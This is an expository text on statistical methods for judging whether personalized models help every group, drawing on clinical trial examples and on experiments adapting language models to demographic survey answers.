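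*Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) proved that in large samples, and under some further conditions, the errors of an honest forest follow a bell curve centered on zero. Researchers can therefore calculate confidence intervals. Chernozhukov and colleagues object that the proof applies only when there are very few characteristics, which excludes many cases where people want to use a forest. Honesty also leaves fewer ratings for each task. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) notes that honesty requires large samples, and that forests without it did better in one simulation designed to resemble a randomized trial.

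### How to check an estimate without knowing the truth

Researchers can't compare a person's predicted effect with the actual effect, but they can compare averages for groups of people. Chernozhukov and colleagues randomly split the participants in half and train a machine learning method of any kind on one half. They use it to predict an effect for everyone in the other half, sort those people into groups by predicted effect, and calculate the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people in each group. These differences are called sorted group average treatment effects.

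The table shows an invented result for three groups of equal size, where the gain is the adapted model's rating minus the generic model's.

| Group | Average predicted gain | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of predictions | 0 | 4 |
| Middle third | 5 | 5 |
| Highest third | 10 | 6 |

The predictions put the groups in the right order but greatly exaggerated the differences between them. Chernozhukov and colleagues measure this with the slope of the best straight line relating true effects to predicted ones:

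slope = Cov(true effect, predicted effect) / Var(predicted effect)

Analysts can estimate the slope from a randomized experiment without knowing anyone's true effect. The slope is 1 if the predictions are perfect, and 0 if effects don't vary or the predictions are unrelated to how they vary. In the table, the observed gain rises by 2 points while the predicted gain rises by 10, so the slope is about 0.2. A slope significantly above zero is evidence that effects vary and that the predictions capture some of the variation.

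The result depends on which people land in which half of the data, and an analyst could keep re-splitting until they get the answer they hoped for. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend using many random splits, taking the median p-value and doubling it, so an analyst with a median of 0.02 reports 0.04. They also assume that the true group averages rise in the predicted order, which makes the estimates more precise if the assumption is right. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (Imai and Li, 2022) does not make this assumption, which seems safer when the check is meant to test whether the predicted order is right.

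If an adapted model is expensive to run, a company might offer it only to the users who would gain most, so it only needs to rank users by how much they would gain. To evaluate such a ranking, Yadlowsky, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, take the average effect among the top-ranked share of people and subtract the average effect among everyone. In the table, this difference is 6 − 5 = 1 for the top third, 5.5 − 5 = 0.5 for the top two thirds and 0 for the whole sample. A rank-weighted average treatment effect is a weighted average of these differences over all possible shares. A ranking unrelated to the true effects should score about zero.

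This measure would not change if the predicted gains in the table were −50, 5 and 60, since the order would be the same. A developer who believed those numbers would take the adapted model away from a third of users, although they gain 4 points from it. Predictions used for decisions like this must also be calibrated, meaning that the predicted effects match the observed ones in size. One measure of calibration is a pseudo R-squared:

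1 − (average gap between predicted and observed effects) / (average gap between the overall effect and observed effects)

where the averages are taken over the groups and the gaps ignore the sign. In the table, the first average is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67 and the second is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, so the score is 1 − 4 = −3. Predicting the overall gain of 5 for everyone would score 0. The predictions are therefore worse than no personalization at all as a guide to how much each group gains, even though they rank the groups correctly.

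Medical researchers also use the c-for-benefit. They pair each treated patient with an untreated patient who has the same or a similar predicted effect, and take the difference between their outcomes as the pair's observed effect. The c-for-benefit is the probability that, of two pairs with different observed effects, the pair with the better observed effect also has the better predicted effect. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

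The highest possible c-for-benefit is 1, but even a perfect model would usually score far lower, because luck has so much influence on patients' outcomes. Suppose every patient has a 60% risk of death without a drug, and the drug cuts that risk to 50% in half of them and does nothing for the rest. A model that sorted every patient into the correct half would score only about 0.53, counting tied predictions as half right.

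### Seventeen methods on two stroke trials

In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) applied these checks to two of the largest trials in stroke medicine. The International Stroke Trial enrolled 19,435 patients in 467 hospitals, and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial enrolled 21,106 in 413 hospitals. Both trials randomly assigned patients to get aspirin or not soon after a suspected stroke. Chen and colleagues tried 17 methods, including all those described above and two neural networks. The methods predicted aspirin's effect from 16 characteristics, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, plus three more in the International Stroke Trial.

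The researchers trained each method on two thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the rest. This is an easy test, because the test patients came from the same trial and differed from the training patients only by chance. The table gives some of the methods' results on the International Stroke Trial, where the outcome was death or dependency after six months. BART adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

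| Method | Pseudo R-squared, training | Pseudo R-squared, test | c-for-benefit, training | c-for-benefit, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner, logistic regression | 0.144 | −0.641 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| T-learner, logistic regression | 0.685 | −1.701 | 0.541 | 0.502 |
| T-learner, random forest | 0.245 | −5.855 | 0.972 | 0.491 |
| X-learner, BART | 0.430 | 0.426 | 0.551 | 0.522 |
| DR-learner, random forest | 0.538 | −5.362 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
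| Causal forest | 0.083 | 0.053 | 0.593 | 0.507 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.062 | −0.014 | 0.524 | 0.524 |

The T-learner with random forests had an almost perfect c-for-benefit in training but did no better than guessing in testing, probably because it memorized the training data. If a patient on aspirin died, the forest fitted to aspirin patients would predict a high risk for that patient, so aspirin would look harmful. The prediction would then look accurate in training because it was scored against the same death. On new patients, the method's predicted effects were nearly seven times as far from the observed effects as they would have been if it had predicted the average effect for everyone.

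Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was consistently reliable, partly because none scored close to 1 in both training and testing. That standard is too strict for the c-for-benefit. The negative pseudo R-squared values and the sharp drops between training and testing are better evidence for their conclusion.

The pseudo R-squared of the X-learner with BART barely changed in the International Stroke Trial, but it fell from 0.592 to −2.660 in the Chinese trial. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports the Chinese scores. With 17 methods tested, one may well succeed in one trial by luck. Methods trained on one trial and tested on the other did no better overall. A neural network called CVAE kept its score when trained on the International Stroke Trial (0.467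 in training and 0.492 in the Chinese trial), but scored −3.190 when trained on the Chinese trial and tested on the International Stroke Trial.

The model-based concordance for benefit is a variant of the c-for-benefit that replaces patients' observed outcomes with the model's own predictions. For the T-learner with logistic regression, it barely changed between training (0.553) and testing (0.551), even though the pseudo R-squared fell sharply. Measures like this can't easily detect wrong predictions because they use those predictions in place of real outcomes.

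### Whether there was anything to find

However, aspirin may help nearly all stroke patients by about the same small amount. In these trials, it reduced the number of patients who died or were left dependent by about 13 per 1,000. If that benefit hardly varies, no method could have predicted who benefits more, and a c-for-benefit near 0.5 is the correct result.

Chen and colleagues reply that aspirin's effect probably varies. They cite research suggesting that aspirin inhibits blood clotting less in postmenopausal women than in men who have had a stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. They call this evidence suggestive. It is weak, and it resembles the old claim that aspirin prevents strokes only in men.

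Their other, more convincing reply is that if effects don't vary, a good method should predict roughly the same effect for everyone, and most of these methods did not. Most divided patients into those whom aspirin would supposedly help and those whom it would supposedly harm. A doctor who followed these predictions would have withheld a useful drug from some patients for no reason. The objection is a fair defense of the causal forest and its Bayesian version, whose pseudo R-squared stayed close to zero within both trials. On new patients from the same trial, they were about as accurate as predicting the average effect for everyone, which is nearly the right behavior if effects don't vary. Even so, the causal forest's pseudo R-squared fell to −1.374 when Chen and colleagues trained it on the International Stroke Trial and tested it on the Chinese one.

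The trials therefore show that these methods often find differences that don't exist, but not how well they would detect large, real ones. Chen and colleagues studied this by simulating 20,000 patients with 20 characteristics, some of which changed the treatment's effect, and generating the outcomes with a logistic model. Logistic regression estimated the effects accurately as both a T-learner and an S-learner, while causal forests and the T-learner with random forests did poorly. All the methods failed when they were given only six characteristics that had little influence on the effect.

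The comparison between methods somewhat favors logistic regression, because it had the same form as the process that produced the data. Forests might do better in another simulation. But the simulations show that 20,000 people can be enough if effects vary, the analyst picks a suitable model and the study records the characteristics that matter. The plots that Chen and colleagues used to compare training and test results also distinguished good estimates from bad ones, so these checks seem to work. Logistic regression did badly in the real trials, which suggests that at least one of those three conditions did not hold there.

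An evaluator of adapted models would face the same uncertainty. Age and political leaning are easy to record, but they may have little to do with who gains from an adapted model. The gains might depend instead on how much a person already knows about the topic or how much time they have. In that case, neither more demographic data nor a better algorithm would help.

### Risk modeling and effect modeling

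All of the methods so far try to predict the effect itself, which is called effect modeling. The PATH statement, which an expert panel published in 2020, distinguishes this from risk modeling. In risk modeling, researchers first predict each patient's risk of the bad outcome, ignoring treatment, and then check whether the treatment's effect changes with that risk. Because they combine all of a patient's characteristics into a single score, they have only one interaction to test.

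The statement recommends risk modeling whenever a treatment works overall, because the same proportional benefit means a larger absolute benefit for people at higher risk. It recommends effect modeling when researchers know or strongly suspect that particular characteristics change the effect, but warns that effect models easily pick up false differences.

In *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, Huber, Beilstein and colleagues (2025) demonstrate risk modeling in four steps on the Third International Stroke Trial, which compared the clot-dissolving drug alteplase with placebo.

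1. They predicted each of 3,010 patients' chance of being alive and independent after six months from characteristics recorded at the start, leaving out which treatment the patient got.
2. They tested whether alteplase's effect varied with this predicted chance (p = 0.0003).
3. They divided the patients into quarters by predicted chance.
4. They estimated the effect in each quarter.

Overall, alteplase changed the share of patients who did well by −1.5 percentage points (confidence interval −4.9 to 1.9). It seemed to harm the quarter of patients with the best prospects and may have helped the half with the worst. The estimated effect varied much less by age or sex, because patients of the same age or sex can have very different prospects.

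The p-value would qualify for the best answer on the relevant ICEMAN item, but the trial found no overall benefit, and the PATH statement advises particular care in that situation. A constant proportional benefit also would not explain how a drug could help some patients and harm others. Huber and colleagues argue that the analysis was reasonable because alteplase is known to be dangerous for some patients.

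For an adapted model, the closest equivalent to a patient's risk is how badly the generic model serves a person. An evaluator could use existing ratings to predict, from people's characteristics, how they would rate the generic model. A new study would then test whether people with low predicted ratings gain more from the adapted model. This requires one test instead of one for each group. The prediction has to come from other people's ratings, because people who happen to rate the generic model unusually low will tend to rate the next model higher, whichever model it is. The study should compare the adapted model with the pooled model, because the worst-served people may gain most from pooled training alone.

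There is also less reason to expect a pattern here than in medicine. Someone whom the generic model serves badly has more to gain, but the adapted model might serve that person just as badly, so the evaluator would have to test whether they benefit.

### What happened when researchers used these models

Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and applied models of how treatment effects vary to data from 162 randomized trials. The reports contained 31 risk models and 41 effect models. The reviewers used an adapted version of ICEMAN to rate every claim that effects varied, and counted a claim as credible if its rating was at least moderate.

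| | Risk models | Effect models |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed that effects vary | 23 | 31 |
| Claim rated credible | 20 (87%) | 10 (32%) |

Most of the credible findings would also matter to patients. In 24 of the 65 reports, the reviewers judged the differences credible and large enough to justify treating some patients differently. For example, a blood thinner had a strong overall benefit in people with cancer but none in the two thirds at lowest risk of clots, who still had more bleeding.

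The gap between 87% and 32% partly reflects how ICEMAN works. A risk model scores well almost automatically because it tests a single score, usually with cut points chosen in advance, and decades of evidence show that absolute benefit rises with risk. The typical effect model tested 17 characteristics, often with little earlier evidence for any of them. Selby and colleagues acknowledge this, and disclose that two of them, including David Kent, were closely involved in producing the PATH statement. The percentages show which claims are better supported, but they don't measure how many are true.

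There is more direct evidence that effect models are unstable. Two teams applied causal forests to the same two trials of intensive blood pressure treatment, and only one found that the effect varied. In a trial of the blood thinner dabigatran, one team reported that three characteristics changed the drug's effect, while another tried four machine learning methods on the same data and found none. In one report, the results changed when the researchers changed the random seed. In seven reports, researchers fitted both risk and effect models to the same data, and the effect model added something new in only one. That model showed that steroids for pneumonia helped patients with high levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that the risk model had not included.

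External validation made the biggest difference to an effect model's credibility. This means checking predicted effects against those observed in people from another trial, or at least from other hospitals or a later period. Only 10 of the 41 effect models had been externally validated, and the reviewers rated 9 of them as credible, compared with 1 of the other 31. The one validated model they did not rate as credible used data from the International Stroke Trial, the trial in which Chen and colleagues' methods did so badly.

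Nine out of ten is less impressive than it looks, because good performance in external validation usually raised the rating to moderate by rule. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a model that fails. But some of the successes are hard to dismiss. Several trials had found no overall difference between lower and higher oxygen targets for patients on ventilators. One team trained a model on one of these trials and used it to predict effects in another. In the second trial, the patients it had picked out did better on the target it predicted would help them, whether lower or higher (p = 0.02). If that finding holds up, the same target helped some patients and harmed others, which the overall averages did not show.

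A random held-out test set is not external validation, because it comes from the same study. For adapted models, an external test would need new raters and new prompts, and preferably a different research team. Sample size is also an obstacle. The effect models in the review used a median of 2,294 patients and were mostly not credible, while PRISM-X, the follow-up study of individually fine-tuned models, had 530 raters. Collecting many ratings from each person reduces the noise in that person's ratings but does not add more kinds of people. With a few hundred raters, an evaluator would do better to test one score chosen in advance than to use a forest to search for the groups that benefit.

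## When the data cannot show whether every group gains

An evaluator who gives up looking for the groups that gain most still has to find out whether any group loses. This takes only one average per group, but it soon becomes impossible as the number of groups grows beyond a few. Researchers who study medical prediction models have calculated the approximate limit.

### Better overall, worse for some

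Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained two models to detect sleep apnea, a disorder in which people repeatedly stop breathing while asleep. Both models used the same method and health data on 1,152 people, but only the personalized model also used each person's sex and age group. The table shows each model's error rate for each group.

| Group | People | Generic model's error | Personalized model's error | Gain (points) |
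|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 |

On the training data, personalization cut the overall error by 1 point but raised it for young men and older women. The increases amount to one or two more errors among the young men and about three more among the older women. On held-out patients, the personalized model's overall error was 34.2%, 1 point higher than the generic model's, and the worst-affected group's error rose by 9.6 points. Training a separate model for each group cut the overall held-out error by 7.0 points. Error fell by 21.7 points for one group but rose by 7.8 for another. The held-out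 data included only about ten people from each of the under-30 groups, so even changes this large may be partly due to chance.

Such losses can also happen without bad luck. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an invented example in which 25 young men and 25 older women are ill, while 24 young women and 27 older men are healthy. A generic model with no other useful information classifies everyone as healthy and makes 50 errors. The personalized model adds one adjustment for being young and another for being female. The first has to be large enough to classify young men as ill, and the second large enough to classify older women as ill. Young women get both adjustments, so the model classifies them as ill too. The errors fall from 50 to 24, but all 24 are young women whom the generic model had classified correctly. A more flexible model could give young women their own adjustment, but would have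 to learn it from their data alone.

### Two conditions for fair use

Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that a model should use people's group membership only if it meets two conditions. Write R_g(h) for the error rate of model h in group g, h₀ for the generic model and h_g for the personalized model's predictions for group g. The conditions are

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) for every group g

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every pair of groups g and g′

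The first condition, rationality, means that no group does better with the generic model. The second, envy-freeness, means that no group does better by reporting another group's identity. If both hold, people who want accurate predictions have no reason, on average, to hide or misstate their group.

A model that predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury failed both conditions. Adding sex and race cut its overall error rate by 1.4 points but raised the rate by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. Men in the "other" category would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported any race besides "other".

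In four of six clinical datasets, the most common way of adding group attributes caused a violation for at least one group, measured by error rate and statistically significant at the 10% level. Checking both conditions for d groups takes d² tests, or 36 for six groups. If personalization made no difference to anyone, an evaluator who did not correct for multiple testing would still expect about 3.6 false alarms at that level.

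In these studies, the generic model was trained on the same people's data with the group attributes removed. The closest equivalent in alignment is therefore the pooled model. A group-adaptive language model then meets the rationality condition if no group's targeting gain is negative.

### The smallest gain

Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, reduced the rationality condition to a single number, the benefit of personalization:

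γ = min over all groups g of [R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_p)]

where h_p is the personalized model. If γ is negative, at least one group is worse off. For ratings, where higher is better, the subtraction goes the other way.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this on census data, using sex, race and immigration status to form eight groups. In an audit of 24,720 people, personalization cut the overall error from 19.5% to 19.3%. But γ was −2.8 points, because error rose by that much in a group of 667 nonwhite men.

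An estimate of γ tends to be too low. Suppose eight groups each truly gain 5 points, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 5. The lowest of the eight estimates will average about −2, so an evaluator who reported it would usually conclude that a helpful model had harmed at least one group. The bias grows with the number of groups because each additional group is another chance for a low estimate.

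### A limit on every possible test

Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore framed the problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that at least one group loses, and the alternative is that every group gains at least ε, the smallest gain worth having. The evaluator can err by approving a model that harms a group or by rejecting one that helps every group. The error probability is the average of the rates of these two errors, so a coin toss would give 50%.

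The proof compares two situations that are hard to tell apart. In one, every group gains ε. In the other, one group gains nothing and the rest gain ε, but the evaluator doesn't know which group to look at. Each additional binary attribute doubles the number of groups that might be the unlucky one and halves the number of people in each. If d groups have m people each, then for yes-or-no predictions the sum of the two error rates is, in the worst case, at least

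1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d

The lower bound on error can rise sharply when one attribute is added. With data on all 8 billion people alive and an ε of 1 percentage point, the bound is 13% for 18 binary attributes and 97% for 19. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe these figures as average error rates, but their proof bounds the sum of the two rates, so the average at 19 attributes is at least 48.5%, close to the 50% of a coin toss. With 50,000 people, a large number for a medical dataset, the limit is three attributes.

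They also offer a rule of thumb that testing is unreliable when there are more groups than people per group. This rule is too lenient. With 50,000 people and four attributes, each of the 16 groups has 3,125 people, so the rule does not flag testing as unreliable, even though four attributes already exceed their own limit.

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, tightened the bound, which lowers the limit for the whole world's population from 19 attributes to 17. They also extended it to continuous outcomes, such as ratings, and to groups of different sizes. If individual gains follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and group j has m_j people, then the average error of any test is at least

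½ × (1 − (1/(2√d)) × √(A − 1))

where A is the average of exp(m_j ε²/σ²) over the d groups. If the formula gives a negative number, the bound is zero.

### The bound for 1,000 raters

Suppose 1,000 people, about twice as many as in PRISM-X, each rate an adapted model and a pooled model. The difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 25 points, and the evaluator wants to know whether every group gains at least 5 points. A simple test approves the adapted model if the smallest estimated group gain is above a cutoff, chosen to minimize the test's average error on the two situations in the proof. The last column of the table gives that error.

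| Binary attributes | Groups | Raters per group | Lower bound for any test | Error of the simple test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 250 | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 125 | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 16 | 62 | 29% | 39% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 43% | 46% |
| 6 | 64 | 15 | 47% | 49% |

Dividing people by sex, two age bands and two political leanings makes eight groups. With six attributes, the evaluator's verdict is about as reliable as a coin toss. A bound of zero, as in the row for three attributes, means only that the mathematics does not rule out a reliable test.

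The bound can be especially misleading when groups differ in size. If one of 16 groups has 400 raters and the other 15 have 40 each, the large group dominates the average. The bound then falls from 29% to zero, even though most groups have fewer people than before. Applying the formula to only the 15 small groups gives 37%, which is a better guide.

Cornelis and colleagues encountered this limit in hospital data on 13,337 patients. They predicted whether each patient would stay more than three days, with and without using age and race, and set ε at 0.2 percentage points. Personalization cut the overall error by 0.26 points but raised it by 2.2 points among the 696 younger nonwhite patients. The bound was over 40%, so no test could reliably certify a gain as small as 0.2 points in every group. A loss ten times as large may still be detectable, so an evaluator worried about this group could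 test for harm directly, as Cornelis and colleagues suggest for a model already in use.

When the same team predicted the exact length of stay instead, every group's measured gain was above the threshold ε of 0.002 (the smallest was 0.0021), and the bound was below 5%. The researchers concluded that every group benefited, but this was premature, because a low bound doesn't show that their particular test was reliable. They approved the model if the smallest estimated gain reached ε. Under that rule, a model whose smallest true gain was exactly ε would be rejected at least about half the time.

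### How pessimistic the bounds are

These worst-case results show that some situations would defeat any test, but a real dataset may be easier. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated γ on data based on the census records, their errors were only slightly smaller than the corresponding worst-case bound.

In the worst case for yes-or-no predictions, the two models disagree about every person, so exactly one of them is right each time. Real models trained on similar data agree most of the time. If they disagree about only 5% of people, individual gains vary much less, and the same bound requires about one twentieth as many people.

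Evaluators can also assume that the groups' gains are related, for instance that the gain for young women equals an effect of youth plus an effect of sex. Data from every young person and every woman then help to estimate that gain, so the test needs far fewer people. But the same assumption led to all the healthy young women in the invented example being misclassified. It makes testing easier by assuming that no harm affects only one combination of attributes, and that may be the harm the evaluator most needs to detect.

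### A test of the average instead

An evaluator can more easily test whether personalization improves the average outcome than whether the worst-off group gains. The K-fold Personalization Test, which Li and Brunskill developed and used on the depression trial, estimates ψ, the average outcome under the best personalized rule minus the average outcome under the best single option.

Like an honest causal tree, the test makes its choices on one part of the data and its estimates on another.

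1. It shuffles the data and splits them into six parts.
2. It uses three parts to learn a rule and pick the best single option.
3. It uses two more parts to predict outcomes and, where necessary, to estimate each person's chance of having received each option.
4. On the last part, it estimates the difference between the rule and the single option, with the same kind of correction as the DR-learner.
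5. It rotates the parts, repeats everything for many shuffles, averages the results and checks whether the average is significantly above zero.

Li and Brunskill prove that no comparable estimator has a smaller variance than the one their test uses, provided the sample is large and the best rule is easy enough to learn. This gives the test as much power as possible. They also applied it to data from a trial of Job Corps, an American job training program, after altering the wages of participants aged 18 and 19 so that training harmed them. Using the test, they found that assigning training by age would raise average wages by $10.10 a week (standard error 2.77). A simpler method, which split the data in half only once, missed the effect in 11% of random splits.

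Choosing jokes by each person's past ratings beat telling everyone the most popular joke by 0.134 points out of 5 (standard error 0.021). Among 199,517 people taking online courses, choosing between study interventions raised completion by an estimated 0.18 percentage points (standard error 0.26), so any benefit was probably small. A non-significant result is evidence only against the kind of rule tested, so a rule using other characteristics might still work.

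The guarantee against false positives assumes that one option is clearly best on average. It doesn't cover cases where two models tie overall because one suits women as well as the other suits men, even though personalization would be especially valuable there.

A positive ψ can coexist with a negative γ. Suppose adapted models gain 4 points over the pooled model for 90% of users and lose 6 points for the other 10%. Giving everyone their group's model raises the average by 3 points, but γ is −6. The best rule would keep the pooled model for the 10% and raise the average by 3.6 points. A significant result would therefore show that some personalized rule is worth having, but not that the developer's system is safe for every group. Conversely, in the first invented table, every group gains at least 6 points over the generic model, but ψ is zero because the pooled model is just as good for everyone.

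### What to do when a gain is untestable

Claiming that every group gains requires a significant gain in each group separately. The tests need no correction for multiplicity, because the claim fails if any one of them fails, and adding groups only makes it harder to pass. Requiring every test to succeed does lower power, however. The table uses the same standard deviation of 25 points, with groups of equal size, a one-sided 5% test in each group and an 80% chance that all the tests succeed.

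| Groups | Raters needed if every group gains 5 points | Gain every group would need with 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (overall average) | 155 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 420 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1,060 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 2,540 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 5,920 | 12.2 |
| 64 | 30,200 | 27.5 |

The easiest remedy is to use fewer groups. With 1,000 raters, an evaluator who compares two groups instead of eight can detect gains as small as 3.2 points rather than 8. But if the developer still trains eight models and merges the groups only in the evaluation, a gain in one group can hide a loss in another. The model should therefore use fewer attributes too. For the kidney patients, Suriyakumar and colleagues calculated that not asking men about their race would have reduced the test error by 1%.

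An evaluator can also settle for detecting only larger gains. This is reasonable if small gains would not justify the trouble of personalizing. Cornelis and colleagues warn that ε should reflect what a gain is worth in practice, not what the dataset can detect. An evaluator who raises ε from 5 points to 8 to suit the sample makes the test feasible but can no longer tell whether a useful gain of 5 points exists.

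Collecting more data works for a handful of groups. Recruiting equal numbers from each group helps most, because the group with the fewest raters limits the test. With dozens of groups, the number of raters needed becomes unrealistic, and some groups may not have enough members willing to take part.

The remaining choice is to use the generic model, either for everyone or only for the groups without a demonstrated gain. This prevents any loss from personalization, but if a group's apparent loss was only noise, that group gives up a real improvement.

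### Who should have to prove it

Suriyakumar and colleagues favor using race in a clinical model only when there is evidence that it helps, partly because using race can distract from fixing the social causes of poor health. More generally, the burden of proof arguably belongs on whoever wants to personalize. Users may have to reveal something sensitive, such as their HIV status, and they cannot tell from their own results whether personalization makes their group worse off. The developer can test for this and decides how many groups to create. If an untestable model were acceptable by default, a developer could avoid scrutiny by adding attributes until no audit could find a problem.

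The main objection is that this standard favors large groups. A small minority might never have enough raters to demonstrate a gain, so it would have to keep a model trained mostly on other people's preferences, even though nobody has shown that this model serves it better. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that estimating −γ is as hard as estimating γ, so data too weak to show that personalization helps everyone are also too weak to show that withdrawing it would. If the best estimate for a small group is a gain of 5 points with a standard error of 5, the adapted model is probably better for that group than the generic one, provided nobody picked out the group because its result looked good.

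The objection is convincing when personalization places little burden on users and they can easily switch it off. A developer can then reasonably act on its best estimate and keep checking for harm. The objection is much weaker when the system requires sensitive information or assigns people to a group they cannot leave. In those cases, the developer should have to show a gain first. Either way, a company that advertises a benefit for every group should have the data to prove it. With 1,000 raters, it can realistically do so for only a few groups.

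## Evidence from survey answers and recorded ratings

Recruiting enough raters to check many groups is expensive, so many researchers use answers people have already given. Large surveys record people's opinions along with their age, religion or politics, so a researcher can adapt a model to some of a group's answers and test how well it predicts the rest.

### What the design can show

The test usually has four steps.

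1. The researcher sorts respondents into groups and finds each group's most common answer to each question.
2. The researcher sets some of the answers aside.
3. The researcher trains the model on the group's remaining answers, or simply describes the group in the prompt.
4. The researcher asks the adapted model for the answers held back and counts how often it picks the group's most common one.

If the score rises, the model has learned something about the group's recorded opinions, which helps predict how retirees, for example, would answer a survey. But most people use a chatbot to get help, and an opinion survey doesn't record what kind of help they want. A Republican who asks about a tax proposal may want the strongest case against the Republican position. Nobody in the group sees the adapted model's replies, so a higher score can't show that the model serves the group better.

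The score also doesn't account for minority views within the group. If 45% of a group choose answer A, 35% choose B and 20% choose C, a model that answers A gets the maximum score even though most of the group chose a different answer.

### Thirteen American groups

Zhao and colleagues trained adapters on Pew survey answers, starting with 1,330 questions and holding back 265. They used a language model to rewrite each question as a message someone might send to a chatbot, and to write replies supporting each answer option. In every training pair, the preferred reply supported the group's most common answer and the rejected reply supported a different one. Groups in the same category, such as the three income groups, got the same questions and the same number of pairs, so unequal amounts of data can't explain the differences between those groups.

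The researchers adapted four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 groups by three methods, producing 156 adapted versions. The methods were a one-line description in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the preferred replies, and DPO, which also uses the rejected replies. On average, the unadapted models picked a group's most common answer 40% of the time, compared with 41% with the prompt, 45% with SFT and 47% with DPO. The table gives the DPO results by group, averaged over the four models.

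| Group | Before | After DPO | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |
| High school or less | 39.1% | 45.5% | 6.4 |
| Some college | 41.2% | 48.4% | 7.2 |
| College degree | 40.1% | 47.8% | 7.7 |
| Low income | 40.5% | 49.4% | 8.9 |
| Middle income | 40.6% | 47.4% | 6.8 |
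| High income | 39.8% | 46.2% | 6.4 |
| Married or living with a partner | 40.0% | 44.9% | 4.9 |
| Previously married | 40.0% | 46.4% | 6.4 |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% | 8.8 |

Every group gained, but the gap between the best-fitted and worst-fitted groups widened in all five categories. To check whether the widening depended on the choice of test questions, Zhao and colleagues redrew the questions at random 1,000 times and recalculated the differences in gain. The 95% interval excluded zero for politics (a difference of 6.1 points, interval 1.3 to 11.4), gender (6.3 points, 2.5 to 9.9) and marital status (3.6 points, 0.1 to 6.7), but not for education or income.

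The result for politics is the most convincing. The interval for the marital result barely excludes zero, and the result is one of 11 comparisons, so it would probably not remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The gender result shows that women gained more than men, which is not quite the same as a wider gap, because men started 1.8 points ahead and finished 4.6 points behind. The researchers trained each adapter only once, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. However, the political and gender differences appeared in all four base models, which makes such variation a less likely explanation for them.

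The gains could be unequal even if the method treats everyone fairly. Republicans' answers may be further from what these models learned before adaptation, or a group's members may agree less with one another. Zhao and colleagues did not test these explanations.

### Checking whether the gain is targeted

All 13 groups may have gained because the training taught every adapter to choose generally popular answers. To test this, Zhao and colleagues compared each group's own adapter with another group's on questions where two groups in the same category had different most common answers.

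| Method | Own group's version | Another group's version | Significant tests, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% | 0 |
| Prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% | 4 |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% | 12 |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% | 16 |

The values in the first row must be equal because the "own" and "other" versions of an unadapted model are the same model. The 20 tests cover each of the four base models in each of the five categories. Under DPO, the gap was widest for politics (26.8 points) and narrowest for marital status (7.2 points). For middle-income and previously married people, the gap was only about 4 points and not significant.

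Targeting therefore had an effect, but Zhao and colleagues go too far in concluding that none of the gain was general. The two groups' favorite answers differ in each comparison, so the percentages can be added. The unadapted model chose one of the two favorites 58.2% of the time (29.1 + 29.1), and the DPO adapters did so 68.6% of the time (40.6 + 28.0). The adapters had evidently also become better at picking an answer that one group or the other favored.

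A pooled model that had learned this equally well, but favored neither group, would match each group 34.3% of the time. The own-group adapter would beat that model by 6.3 points, a little over half of the 11.5 points by which it beats the unadapted model. This estimate of the gain from targeting is rough because nobody trained the pooled model. It also applies only to questions that divide the groups, where targeting can help most.

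Zhao and colleagues suggest training adapters for random groups of respondents as another control, but they did not run it. If those adapters gained as much as the ones trained for demographic groups, the demographic labels would not explain the gains.

### Side effects on sycophancy

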